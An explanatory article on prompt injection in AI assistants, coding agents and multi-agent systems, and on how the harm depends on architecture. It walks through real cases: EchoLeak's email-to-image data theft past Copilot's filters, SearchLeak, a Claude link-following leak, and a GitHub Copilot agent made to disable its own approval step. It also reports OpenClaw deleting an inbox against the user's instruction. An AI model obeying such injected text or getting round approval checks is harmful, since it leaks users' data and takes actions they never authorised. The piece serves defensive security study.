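# How the severity of AI agent security flaws depends on architecture: assistants, autonomous agents, crews, swarms and meshes

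## Assistants, agents, crews, swarms and meshes, and what severity means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that take in text and continue it. A model by itself can only produce text, but companies now connect models to mailboxes, internal files, web browsers and command lines, so that the output can send a message, delete a file or start a program. Developers usually call such a system an AI agent. Some systems consist of several agents that divide the work.

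All of these systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from someone with no right to instruct it as an instruction. The damage varies greatly with the system's architecture, meaning the data the model can read, the tools it can use and the other agents it can reach. Suppose an employee asks an AI system to summarise a supplier's document, and someone has hidden a sentence in it telling the system to send the company's confidential data to an outside address. A chatbot with no access to other data or tools will at worst write a strange summary. A system that can open the company's files and send mail may leak the data, even if it runs on the same model and the employee has made no mistake.

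### Five architectures

An assistant is a system that answers a person in conversation. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation for the software-security organisation OWASP, arranges AI systems on a ladder. At the bottom are ChatGPT-like apps that connect to little else, and one step up are company chatbots that look up internal documents before they answer. Microsoft's Copilot, which can read a user's mail, belongs with the second group. Systems in this group have access to more data, but they are also more exposed because some of that data comes from strangers.

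An autonomous agent is a single AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, without a person approving each one. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which it works. The model names an action, the surrounding program performs it, and the result goes back to the model as text on which it bases the next action. Every tool result is therefore another place where a hidden instruction can enter. The kind of tool also matters. A calendar tool permits a handful of operations, but with a tool that runs code, the model can write a new program for each purpose and do nearly anything the computer account permits. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, could run commands in this way.

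A crew is a small, designed team of agents with fixed roles, and it is the first of these architectures to involve delegation. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, usually divides the task and decides which agent acts next. Developers build crews with frameworks such as CrewAI. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) calls this tier a closed multi-agent system because all its members work under one system of control.

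A swarm is a group of many agents working in parallel, whose joint behaviour arises from their interaction rather than from a central plan. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, defines a swarm as a group of agents that show coordinated behaviour toward a shared objective. He sets no minimum number of agents. He distinguishes a swarm by its collective behaviour, which becomes complex and hard to predict even where each agent's behaviour is explainable. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 are a real example.

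In a mesh, agents find and call one another directly, often across companies. Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol gives agents from different developers a common way to do this. Neither a swarm nor a mesh has a central director, but members of a swarm share an objective and often an owner, while two agents in a mesh may share only the protocol. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that such an open network needs its own mechanisms for registering agents and vetting what they offer, because no single operator controls all of it.

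None of these labels is standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that "AI agent" has no settled definition, and it counts conversational assistants that can run code as one type of agent. Su and colleagues classify systems by degree of autonomy, so even a simple question-and-answer bot is a level 1 agent, while Siri and Alexa are typically level 2 and AutoGPT is level 3. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore, uses "agentic AI" for a coordinated system of several agents and "AI agent" for a single worker with tools, but says no clear line separates agents from other AI systems.

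A product can also change class while keeping its name. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with ChatGPT built in. With agent mode on, ChatGPT can also click and type in the browser as the user would. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that this mode "expands the security threat surface". The change can be gradual. The survey behind *Securing Agentic AI* found that many organisations start an agent in read-only mode and grant it narrow write permissions once it has proved reliable. After that, a security review from the read-only period is a poor guide to the agent's risks.

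### How prompt injection works

When the employee asks for a summary, the program around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's document into one text. It cuts this text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and the model computes which token is likely to come next given all the tokens before it. The model does not receive the document through a separate channel marked "for reading only".

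*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection differs from an older flaw that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. His example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker only writes something that the system will later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system.

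Developers can put markers around the document and add a warning that nothing between them counts as an instruction. This makes attacks harder. It does not create a hard boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it, because the markers and the warning are also text in the same stream.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a proof. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses one conversion table for everything. The word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in the supplier's document. Later layers of the model then blend information from all positions in the text. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees one of these internal representations and has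 to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate this observer can reach is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. Only in the second case does the error fall to zero. The proof adds that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endlessly many ways. The three researchers conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that the encoding of untrusted text never affects decisions such as whether to use a tool.

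The argument is weaker than its headline suggests. Overlap is obvious for the raw embeddings, but the proof merely assumes it for the representations that govern the model's behaviour, which also carry context and position. A nonzero error also doesn't measure how often a real attack will work. The argument explains reasonably well why nobody should promise perfect prevention, but it is little help in estimating the risk. Pant and colleagues list designs that their result does not cover, including a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate components, and an unmodified model with an ordinary program outside it that decides which tool calls to allow.

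Training can lower the risk a good deal, but so far no training method has ruled it out. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine language models and found that neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) produced a model that reliably separated instructions from data and stayed useful. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including trained ones. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

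Work from November 2026 may partly explain why the problem persists. In adversarial training, a developer runs attack software against a model, collects the injections that succeed and retrains the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack programs on a small model and found that training against the more successful one produced the weaker defence. The first program succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the second on 33.39%. After retraining, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on the first program's injections, and 27.5% of the time against the model trained on the second's. The researchers attribute this partly to attack software finding one trick that works and rewording it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist little besides that trick.

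Their own method rewards the attack software for finding new kinds of trick. Models trained this way almost never failed against injections written in advance. Attackers who could watch the result and revise their text still succeeded on between 0% and 10% of tasks, depending on the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that these attackers had around 250 tries, and that there were only 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them in a model without this training. A 10% success rate is therefore four tasks, which is a good result for a defence.

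Others want to change the model's structure. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of all data, so that the model represents "send" in a document differently from "send" in an instruction. Models with this change separated data from instructions better, even without special safety training. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether full separation is possible. OpenAI, which trains its browser agent against an automated attacker, expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never disappear entirely. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests, which contain little that a filter for suspicious phrases could detect.

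### Severity, and how far harm can reach

If nobody can eliminate the risk of a successful injection, its consequences matter more. A flaw's severity depends on its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can use it, and on the harm that follows. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 scale for software flaws, considers both, as does AIVSS, OWASP's draft extension of CVSS for agents.

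Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test. This rate helps measure exploitability but does not measure harm. An attack that works every time against a chatbot with no tools and no private data may achieve very little. A low rate can also understate exploitability, because an attacker can try many times. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts on average and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing.

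An attack can harm the compromised system itself, for example by making a summary wrong or leaking a conversation. It can also harm systems that the compromised one can reach, such as a mail server, a shared drive or another company's agent. According to the Frontier Model Forum brief, the same injection has limited impact in an agent with narrow permissions but could expose data or change systems in one with wide access to files and stored passwords. To set an upper limit on the harm, David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An actual attack may do less, because a hijacked agent, one that follows an attacker's instruction instead of its user's, can still fail at the task.

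Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that a compromised component can read, change or reach. A mail agent that can open only one shared mailbox has a small blast radius. If the same agent has an administrator's account, its blast radius is every mailbox in the company, even though the model and the flaw are the same. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance on agents with five other agencies from the US and its allies. TechInformed reports that the agencies warned that an agent with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise.

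A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that keeps the blast radius small by limiting what code or an agent can reach. For instance, an agent might analyse a spreadsheet on a temporary virtual computer that holds only a copy of that file and has no network connection. If the agent were hijacked, it could ruin the copy, but it could not send the figures to anyone unless the sandbox failed.

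The harm in these cases often comes through permissions that someone granted properly. A confused deputy is a component that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful access key for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. During a handover, the key passes to another agent that should never have had it. An attacker sends that second agent a request, and the agent uses the key to make a private collection of code public, which GitHub allows because the key is valid.

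Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in ordinary software. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what the deputy may do. He cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A system reading the supplier's document would then have no more authority than the supplier, who has no right to search the company's files. The rule would stop the leak, but it would also prevent much useful work, such as checking the supplier's prices against last year's confidential contracts. The Frontier Model Forum brief concedes that restrictions of this kind generally have this drawback.

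The same brief gives a quick test for this danger. An agent is at high risk of leaking private data when it has access to such data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is removed, the hidden instruction in the supplier's document no longer has a complete path to leak the data.

### One document in five architectures

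What the hidden instruction could do, if it takes hold, depends on which parts of that path each architecture supplies.

- An assistant without tools can return a misleading summary, while one that reads mail and files can pull confidential data into its answer, which becomes a leak if any part of the answer reaches the outside.
- An autonomous agent can find the confidential files and send them itself, and if it can run code it can also use passwords and keys stored on the machine.
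- In a crew, the agent that reads the document may have no mail tool at all, yet it can pass the instruction in its report to another agent that has one.
- In a swarm, the instruction can enter shared notes or messages, and many agents can act on it at once before anyone finds out which of them read the document.
- In a mesh, the instruction can travel to agents that belong to other companies, with data and permissions that the first company does not control.

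*Securing Agentic AI* describes a similar attack. A personnel chatbot answers questions from the company's internal wiki, and an attacker hides an instruction in a page about setting up laptops. When an employee later asks how to view a payslip on a laptop, the chatbot retrieves the page and emails the payroll file to an outside address. No firewall reacts, because the chatbot uses a legitimate mail tool with valid credentials.

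The paper also has a table that pairs each common way of organising an agent's work with a typical weakness. These design patterns can appear in more than one of the five architectures. For example, both a single agent and a crew can run in a loop.

| Design pattern | How the work proceeds | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One fixed step follows another | An injection alters the order of steps or the values that pass between them, which leads to unintended tool use or a leak |
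| Parallel | Several subtasks run at once and the system combines the results | One tainted subtask spoils the combined result if nothing validates it |
| Loop | The system repeats a cycle until the task is complete | Each round brings in untrusted text again, so injected instructions can accumulate or persist |
| Reason and act (ReAct) | Reasoning alternates with tool use | Untrusted tool results directly shape the next action |
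| Coordinator | A central orchestrator directs the work | An orchestrator that handles both untrusted data and sensitive tools becomes a high-impact target |
| Swarm | Agents collaborate by exchanging messages | Injected instructions spread sideways from agent to agent |

The table gives examples of what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does, so it can't be used to rank the patterns from safe to dangerous. The coordinator entry applies when one orchestrator both reads untrusted material and holds the sensitive tools, and a designer can separate those two jobs. According to the paper, patterns affect the likelihood of a successful injection as well as its impact, and a predictable task with fixed steps can use a tighter design, which gives stronger guarantees but less flexibility. Summarising a supplier's document is a very predictable office task, and a system that does only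 that doesn't need a mail tool.

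## Assistants: a chatbot that only answers and a Copilot that reads private mail

A chatbot with no tools, stored data or connection to other systems gives an attacker very little to take. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems on seven features, including the data a system reads, its memory, its tools and its user interface. The simplest chatbots are at the lowest level on all seven. They receive what the user types and return text, so the only route for an attack is from the user's input to the model's output.

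An attack on a chatbot that only answers produces only text, and the attacker is often the user. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear on command. The Economist called this abuse "annoying rather than costly", in an article that Willison quotes on his blog, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. An outsider can also attack indirectly, if a user pastes in a document that contains a hidden instruction.

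### When someone relies on the answer

Those words do harm when a person or a program relies on them. If a hidden instruction makes a chatbot leave a penalty clause out of a contract summary, the company loses nothing until a manager signs the contract, and the manager might notice the omission first. A program that acts on the answer removes that chance. A recruiter might doubt the recommendation to approve the job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, but software that automatically invites every approved applicant would send the invitation anyway.

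A chatbot's wrong answer can cost a user money even without an attack. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

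An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline denied that it was liable for them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

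Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show anything about language models in particular. The chatbot had no power to charge anyone, and Moffatt lost money by trusting it and buying the tickets. The sum was small, but a thousand customers with the same loss would have cost the airline about C$650,000. To cause losses on that scale, an attacker would have to alter something the system reads for every customer, such as a help page, because an instruction typed into one chat normally affects only that chat.

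### How a displayed image can send data out

When the model writes a web address in a simple notation, many chat windows turn it into a link or an image. To show an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the address. The address can also contain extra text, which the server's owner can record. If a hidden instruction makes the model put private information into that text, the browser sends the information to that server when it requests the image.

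A link works the same way but needs a click. In both cases the model writes text without calling a tool, and the browser sends the data, so a chatbot that its developers consider tool-free may still leak data. An attacker can obtain only what is in the model's context, such as earlier messages, pasted documents and stored memories of past chats. Kim and colleagues grade interfaces with image previews one level above text-only interfaces.

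Security researchers have repeatedly reported this general kind of data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. After such a fix, the model could still follow a stranger's instructions but could no longer send out the data it collected.

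### EchoLeak

A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot can expose far more than one in a chatbot on a public website, because Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their own organisation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports a flaw that his team at the security firm Aim found in Copilot. Copilot could search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees could ask it questions, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched that email along with everything else.

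The attack needed one email, from any address, without an attachment or malware. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The email also covered several everyday workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when answering an unrelated question. When an employee asked one, the model received the email alongside internal material. It followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the address of an image.

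*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier that screens incoming text for injections let the email through because it looked like ordinary correspondence. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams site, ran a service that fetched pages from other addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

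Copilot normally names its sources, but the email also contained an instruction not to mention the email. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Every component in this chain used a permission it had. Copilot could read the employee's files, the chat page could load images from Teams, and Teams could fetch outside pages. None of them had permission to send company files to a stranger, but the three permissions together made it possible. This is the confused deputy problem spread across several components, and a reviewer who checked each one separately could easily have missed it.

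"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. An earlier version found by Ravia's team required the user to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but using the Teams service removed that step. Copilot could reach everything the employee could open, but according to Ravia, an attack could take only what was in the model's context, meaning the conversation so far, the material Copilot had fetched for it, and details such as the user's name.

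The flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two CVSS scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both treated the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, without an account or any action by the user, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. They disagreed on two other points:

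- Microsoft marked the "scope" as changed, which in CVSS means that a flaw in one component affects resources under another component's protection. The NVD marked it as unchanged.
- Microsoft also counted a low impact on integrity, the protection of data against unauthorised changes, while the NVD counted none.

Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, changing only the scope would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact would raise it to 8.2. So 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores depend on the architectural judgement of whether Copilot and the data behind it count as one protected system or several.

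Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip those links and images from incoming outside content. It reportedly also added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts, though its answers may then miss something useful.

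There is no sign that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and CISA's assessment of 14 June lists exploitation as "none". Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence on its own. But Microsoft ran the service that the data had to pass through, so it could presumably check better than they could.

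Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but the only known thefts took place in the researchers' own tests. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim to novelty is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot to the malicious material or let the attacker take only very restricted data.

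### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison explained the reasoning behind the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He doubts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. He advises removing one of the three elements, and considers the way to send data out generally the easiest to remove.

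Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state (for example by editing a record or making a purchase) or communicates externally

Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. They can run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or they can have a person approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient, which restricts C. An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could first research on the open web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

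A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and a 2026 experiment by Anthropic suggests that most of them do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding tool and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison's summary, only 13.6% refused. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was presenting an automated alternative to human approval, but even a refusal rate several times higher would be poor protection.

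Applied to the systems described so far, the three conditions look like this:

| System | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | Only what the user pastes in | Only what the user types | None |
| Chatbot that displays outside images | Only what the user pastes in | The conversation and any stored memories | Image addresses |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix | Email from anyone | Mail, files and chats | Image addresses, by way of Teams |

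For data theft, the rule is right in both main cases. The text-only chatbot has no way to send anything, while Copilot met all three conditions. Copilot could not send email by itself, though, so a reviewer who checked only its list of tools would have found only two of the three conditions and passed it. The rule works only if the reviewer also considers what the chat window and the browser do with the model's text.

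The middle row shows a limit of the trifecta as a measure of severity. The trifecta tests whether data can get out, but how much can get out depends on the blast radius. Even a modest chatbot can meet all three conditions if a user pastes a stranger's text into a private conversation. An attacker could then steal that conversation, which may be embarrassing but is rarely as serious as the theft of a company's mail and files.

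### Three assistant flaws from 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot had another flaw of this kind a year after EchoLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that together exposed emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click a link once. The Next Web explains that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. The injected text, which is the untrusted content in the trifecta, was in the link itself, so banning outside email from Copilot's searches would not have prevented the attack.

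Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak, but its severity is even less settled than EchoLeak's. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* says the scores differ because Microsoft counted the required click and the NVD did not. The click alone doesn't explain why Microsoft scored EchoLeak much higher, at 9.3, because a required click would have lowered that score only to 8.2 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. Microsoft must also have judged the scope or the harm differently, although both flaws exposed much the same data.

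The other two flaws involved outward channels that looked harmless. In May 2026, Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without asking for approval. The email went only to the person who owned the data, but it could contain outside images. When the user opened it, the image requests could leak links for downloading the user's files without a further login.

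In July, Willison reported on an attack by Ayush Paul against ordinary Claude chat, which keeps memories of past conversations and can read web pages. Anthropic had foreseen that a page address could carry data out, so it let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the order in which Claude opened the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Claude had no tool for sending messages, but every page request gives the site's owner a little information. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

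All three flaws fit the trifecta. They also suggest that, although outward channels are in principle the easiest part to cut, finding all of them is hard in a product with many features.

### Wrong advice and altered data

The trifecta concerns stolen data, but an assistant can also do serious harm without leaking any. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt the wrong advice without using private data or an outward channel. That was an ordinary error, but an attacker could cause a similar one deliberately. For example, the hidden instruction in the supplier's document could make an assistant report a different bank account in its summary. If a clerk then paid an invoice into that account, the company might lose more than it would from a leaked price list.

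Altered data creates a similar gap. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats corrupting outputs and actions as a separate goal from stealing data. It warns that tampering with the documents an AI system searches can go unnoticed and take effect later. The Rule of Two covers some of this because property C includes changes to data, but it still allows an agent to combine A and C. An assistant that reads public reviews and edits a shop's product pages would satisfy the rule, yet a malicious review could make it publish a false price.

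Willison raised this objection in November 2025 to Meta's original diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". Posting as simonw (2025) on the discussion site Hacker News, he replied that this combination can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for it would spoil the simplicity of the rule.

Meta says the rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It says developers still need other protections, and it explicitly excludes agents' ordinary mistakes and "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in an answer. That limit is fair for a rule about agent design, but it is less clear that misinformation is a lesser harm. A person can check a false answer before acting on it, while EchoLeak's victims had no chance to step in. Even so, the damage from a false answer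 depends on the decision that follows. The tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026) reports that in March 2026, bad advice from one of Meta's internal agents started a chain of events that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta reportedly gave the incident its second-highest severity level. The account is secondhand, and the agent had also posted its advice without approval, so it was more than a simple chatbot.

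OpenAI has built the same limit into ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which became available to individual users in June 2026 and restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because it does not depend on a model's judgement, but he also took it as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that an injection in a web page or an uploaded file could still make an answer less accurate. A clerk who uses Lockdown Mode to summarise the supplier's document would therefore still have to check the bank account before paying.

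## Coding agents: when injected text becomes a running command

A coding agent is an autonomous agent that writes software and can run commands, usually on a programmer's own computer. When an assistant gives a false answer about a payment, a clerk can prevent the loss by checking the bank account before paying. With a coding agent, often nobody checks a command before it runs, so an instruction hidden in something the agent reads can take effect before anyone sees its answer.

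### From a document to a command

A coding agent works in the same loop as other autonomous agents, but many of its tool calls are commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the program around the model (the harness) runs the commands. The loop can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model returns a final message instead of another call.

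Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop. When a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result shapes the next command, so nobody knows in advance which commands the agent will run.

Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to write a script that imports the supplier's prices, and the supplier's document explains the file format. The hidden instruction becomes an action in three steps:

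1. The model asks for the document, and the harness adds its contents, including the hidden instruction, to the text.
2. The model follows the instruction and replies with a command that serves the attacker.
3. The harness runs the command.

The attack produces only text until the harness runs the command, so the harness can still block the attack before then. Once the command runs, the operating system treats it as if the programmer had typed it.

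The harm then depends on what the agent holds at that moment. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes an agent that runs without isolation on a programmer's computer. Such an agent typically has:

- the programmer's files, including source code and personal documents
- passwords and access keys on the computer, which can open other systems
- a network connection, through which it can send data out or download more code
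- the right to publish code, if the programmer has it

A hijacked coding agent can harm people who have never used it. If it adds a harmful line of code to a company's product and nobody notices, every customer who installs the next version will run that code.

### GitHub Copilot and CVE-2025-53773

GitHub Copilot, a coding tool separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that EchoLeak affected, has an agent mode in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how a GitHub researcher tried to make this agent do harm without the user's confirmation. He hid instructions in a GitHub issue, a kind of public bug report, and asked Copilot what the issue was about.

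In two tests, he got the agent to read a GitHub access key from a local file and send it to an outside website. In another, the agent changed a settings file, which made the computer start a program he had chosen, a harmless calculator, before he could review the change. He found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be misled this way, though Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist.

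The calculator test worked because VS Code saved each edit to disk before the user chose whether to keep or undo it, and some settings take effect as soon as the file changes. Outside researchers Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier reported similar weaknesses. In Rehberger's version, an injected instruction made the agent change its own settings so that it no longer had to ask for approval.

The public record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to Rehberger's account. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 (high) and rated the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. A day after the record was published in August 2025, CISA assessed the technical impact as "total" and listed no known exploitation.

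Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher, at 9.3, although EchoLeak mainly exposed data while this flaw could give an attacker control of a computer. The Copilot flaw scored lower because Microsoft rated it harder to exploit, classing it as "local" and as requiring some action by the user. In CVSS, "local" includes attacks in which the victim opens a malicious file, so the attacker can be anywhere. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the same harm would score 9.8 if the flaw were as easy to exploit as EchoLeak. A company that ranked the two flaws by score alone would fix EchoLeak first.

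The record lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate program from VS Code, as the affected product and version 17.14.12 as the fix. GitHub says the agent in VS Code can no longer edit files outside the project folder, and it announced that edits to sensitive files, such as settings, would require confirmation. The agent must also ask before it opens a new web address. These changes limit what a hijacked agent can do without the user's consent and protect the approval step from the agent, but they don't make the model better at recognising injected instructions.

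### Why a command line differs from a list of tools

A developer can list everything a calendar tool may do and block the rest, but can't do the same for a command line, because the agent could use it to run programs it has written that the developer has never seen.

Banning particular commands doesn't solve this, because another command can often achieve the same effect. Anthropic notes that such a rule in Claude Code matches the command as written. For limiting network access, it refers users to the sandbox, which restricts access however a command is worded. Cursor, another coding tool, requires approval for terminal commands by default. Users can exempt trusted commands, but Cursor describes the lists and automatic reviewer that decide which commands can skip approval as "best-effort guardrails".

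Removing the command line would not limit a coding agent to a fixed list of actions either. The agent still needs at least to edit files and run tests. Tests are programs, so an agent with just those two tools can write nearly anything into a test and run it.

Fixed tools carry some of the same risk, because an attacker can combine permitted operations, as EchoLeak did with Copilot, Teams and the browser. But a reviewer can at least examine each operation and look for dangerous combinations. For an agent that writes code, the reviewer instead has to list the files, network addresses and accounts that any program started by the agent can reach.

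### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, shows how large that second list can become. Writing code is only one of its uses. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in late 2025, and by the end of February 2026 more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred it. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

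OpenClaw can control a browser, run commands and exchange messages through more than 20 services, including WhatsApp and Slack. Ying and colleagues criticise it for running directly on the computer, without strict isolation and with the same disk access as its user. It therefore has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to combine only under supervision.

OpenClaw also has persistent memory, which means it saves notes in one session and uses them in later ones. If an injected instruction gets into these notes, it can affect unrelated tasks long after the user has closed the malicious document. Other agents share this risk, including Claude Code, which loads the start of its memory file at the beginning of every session.

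Users can extend OpenClaw with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code. Ying and colleagues report that attackers uploaded poisoned skills there, and that nobody rigorously checked skills before publication. The user installs a skill deliberately and the agent consults it as guidance for its work, so a malicious skill starts with more trust than a stranger's document.

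OpenClaw has also done damage without an attacker. Ying and colleagues describe an incident in which it deleted a user's entire inbox even though the user had told it not to delete any emails. The conversation had grown too long for the model, so the software automatically shortened it and dropped the user's instruction. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can also lose early instructions this way. A safety rule that exists only in the conversation does not limit what the agent's commands can do.

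#### How often OpenClaw did harm in tests

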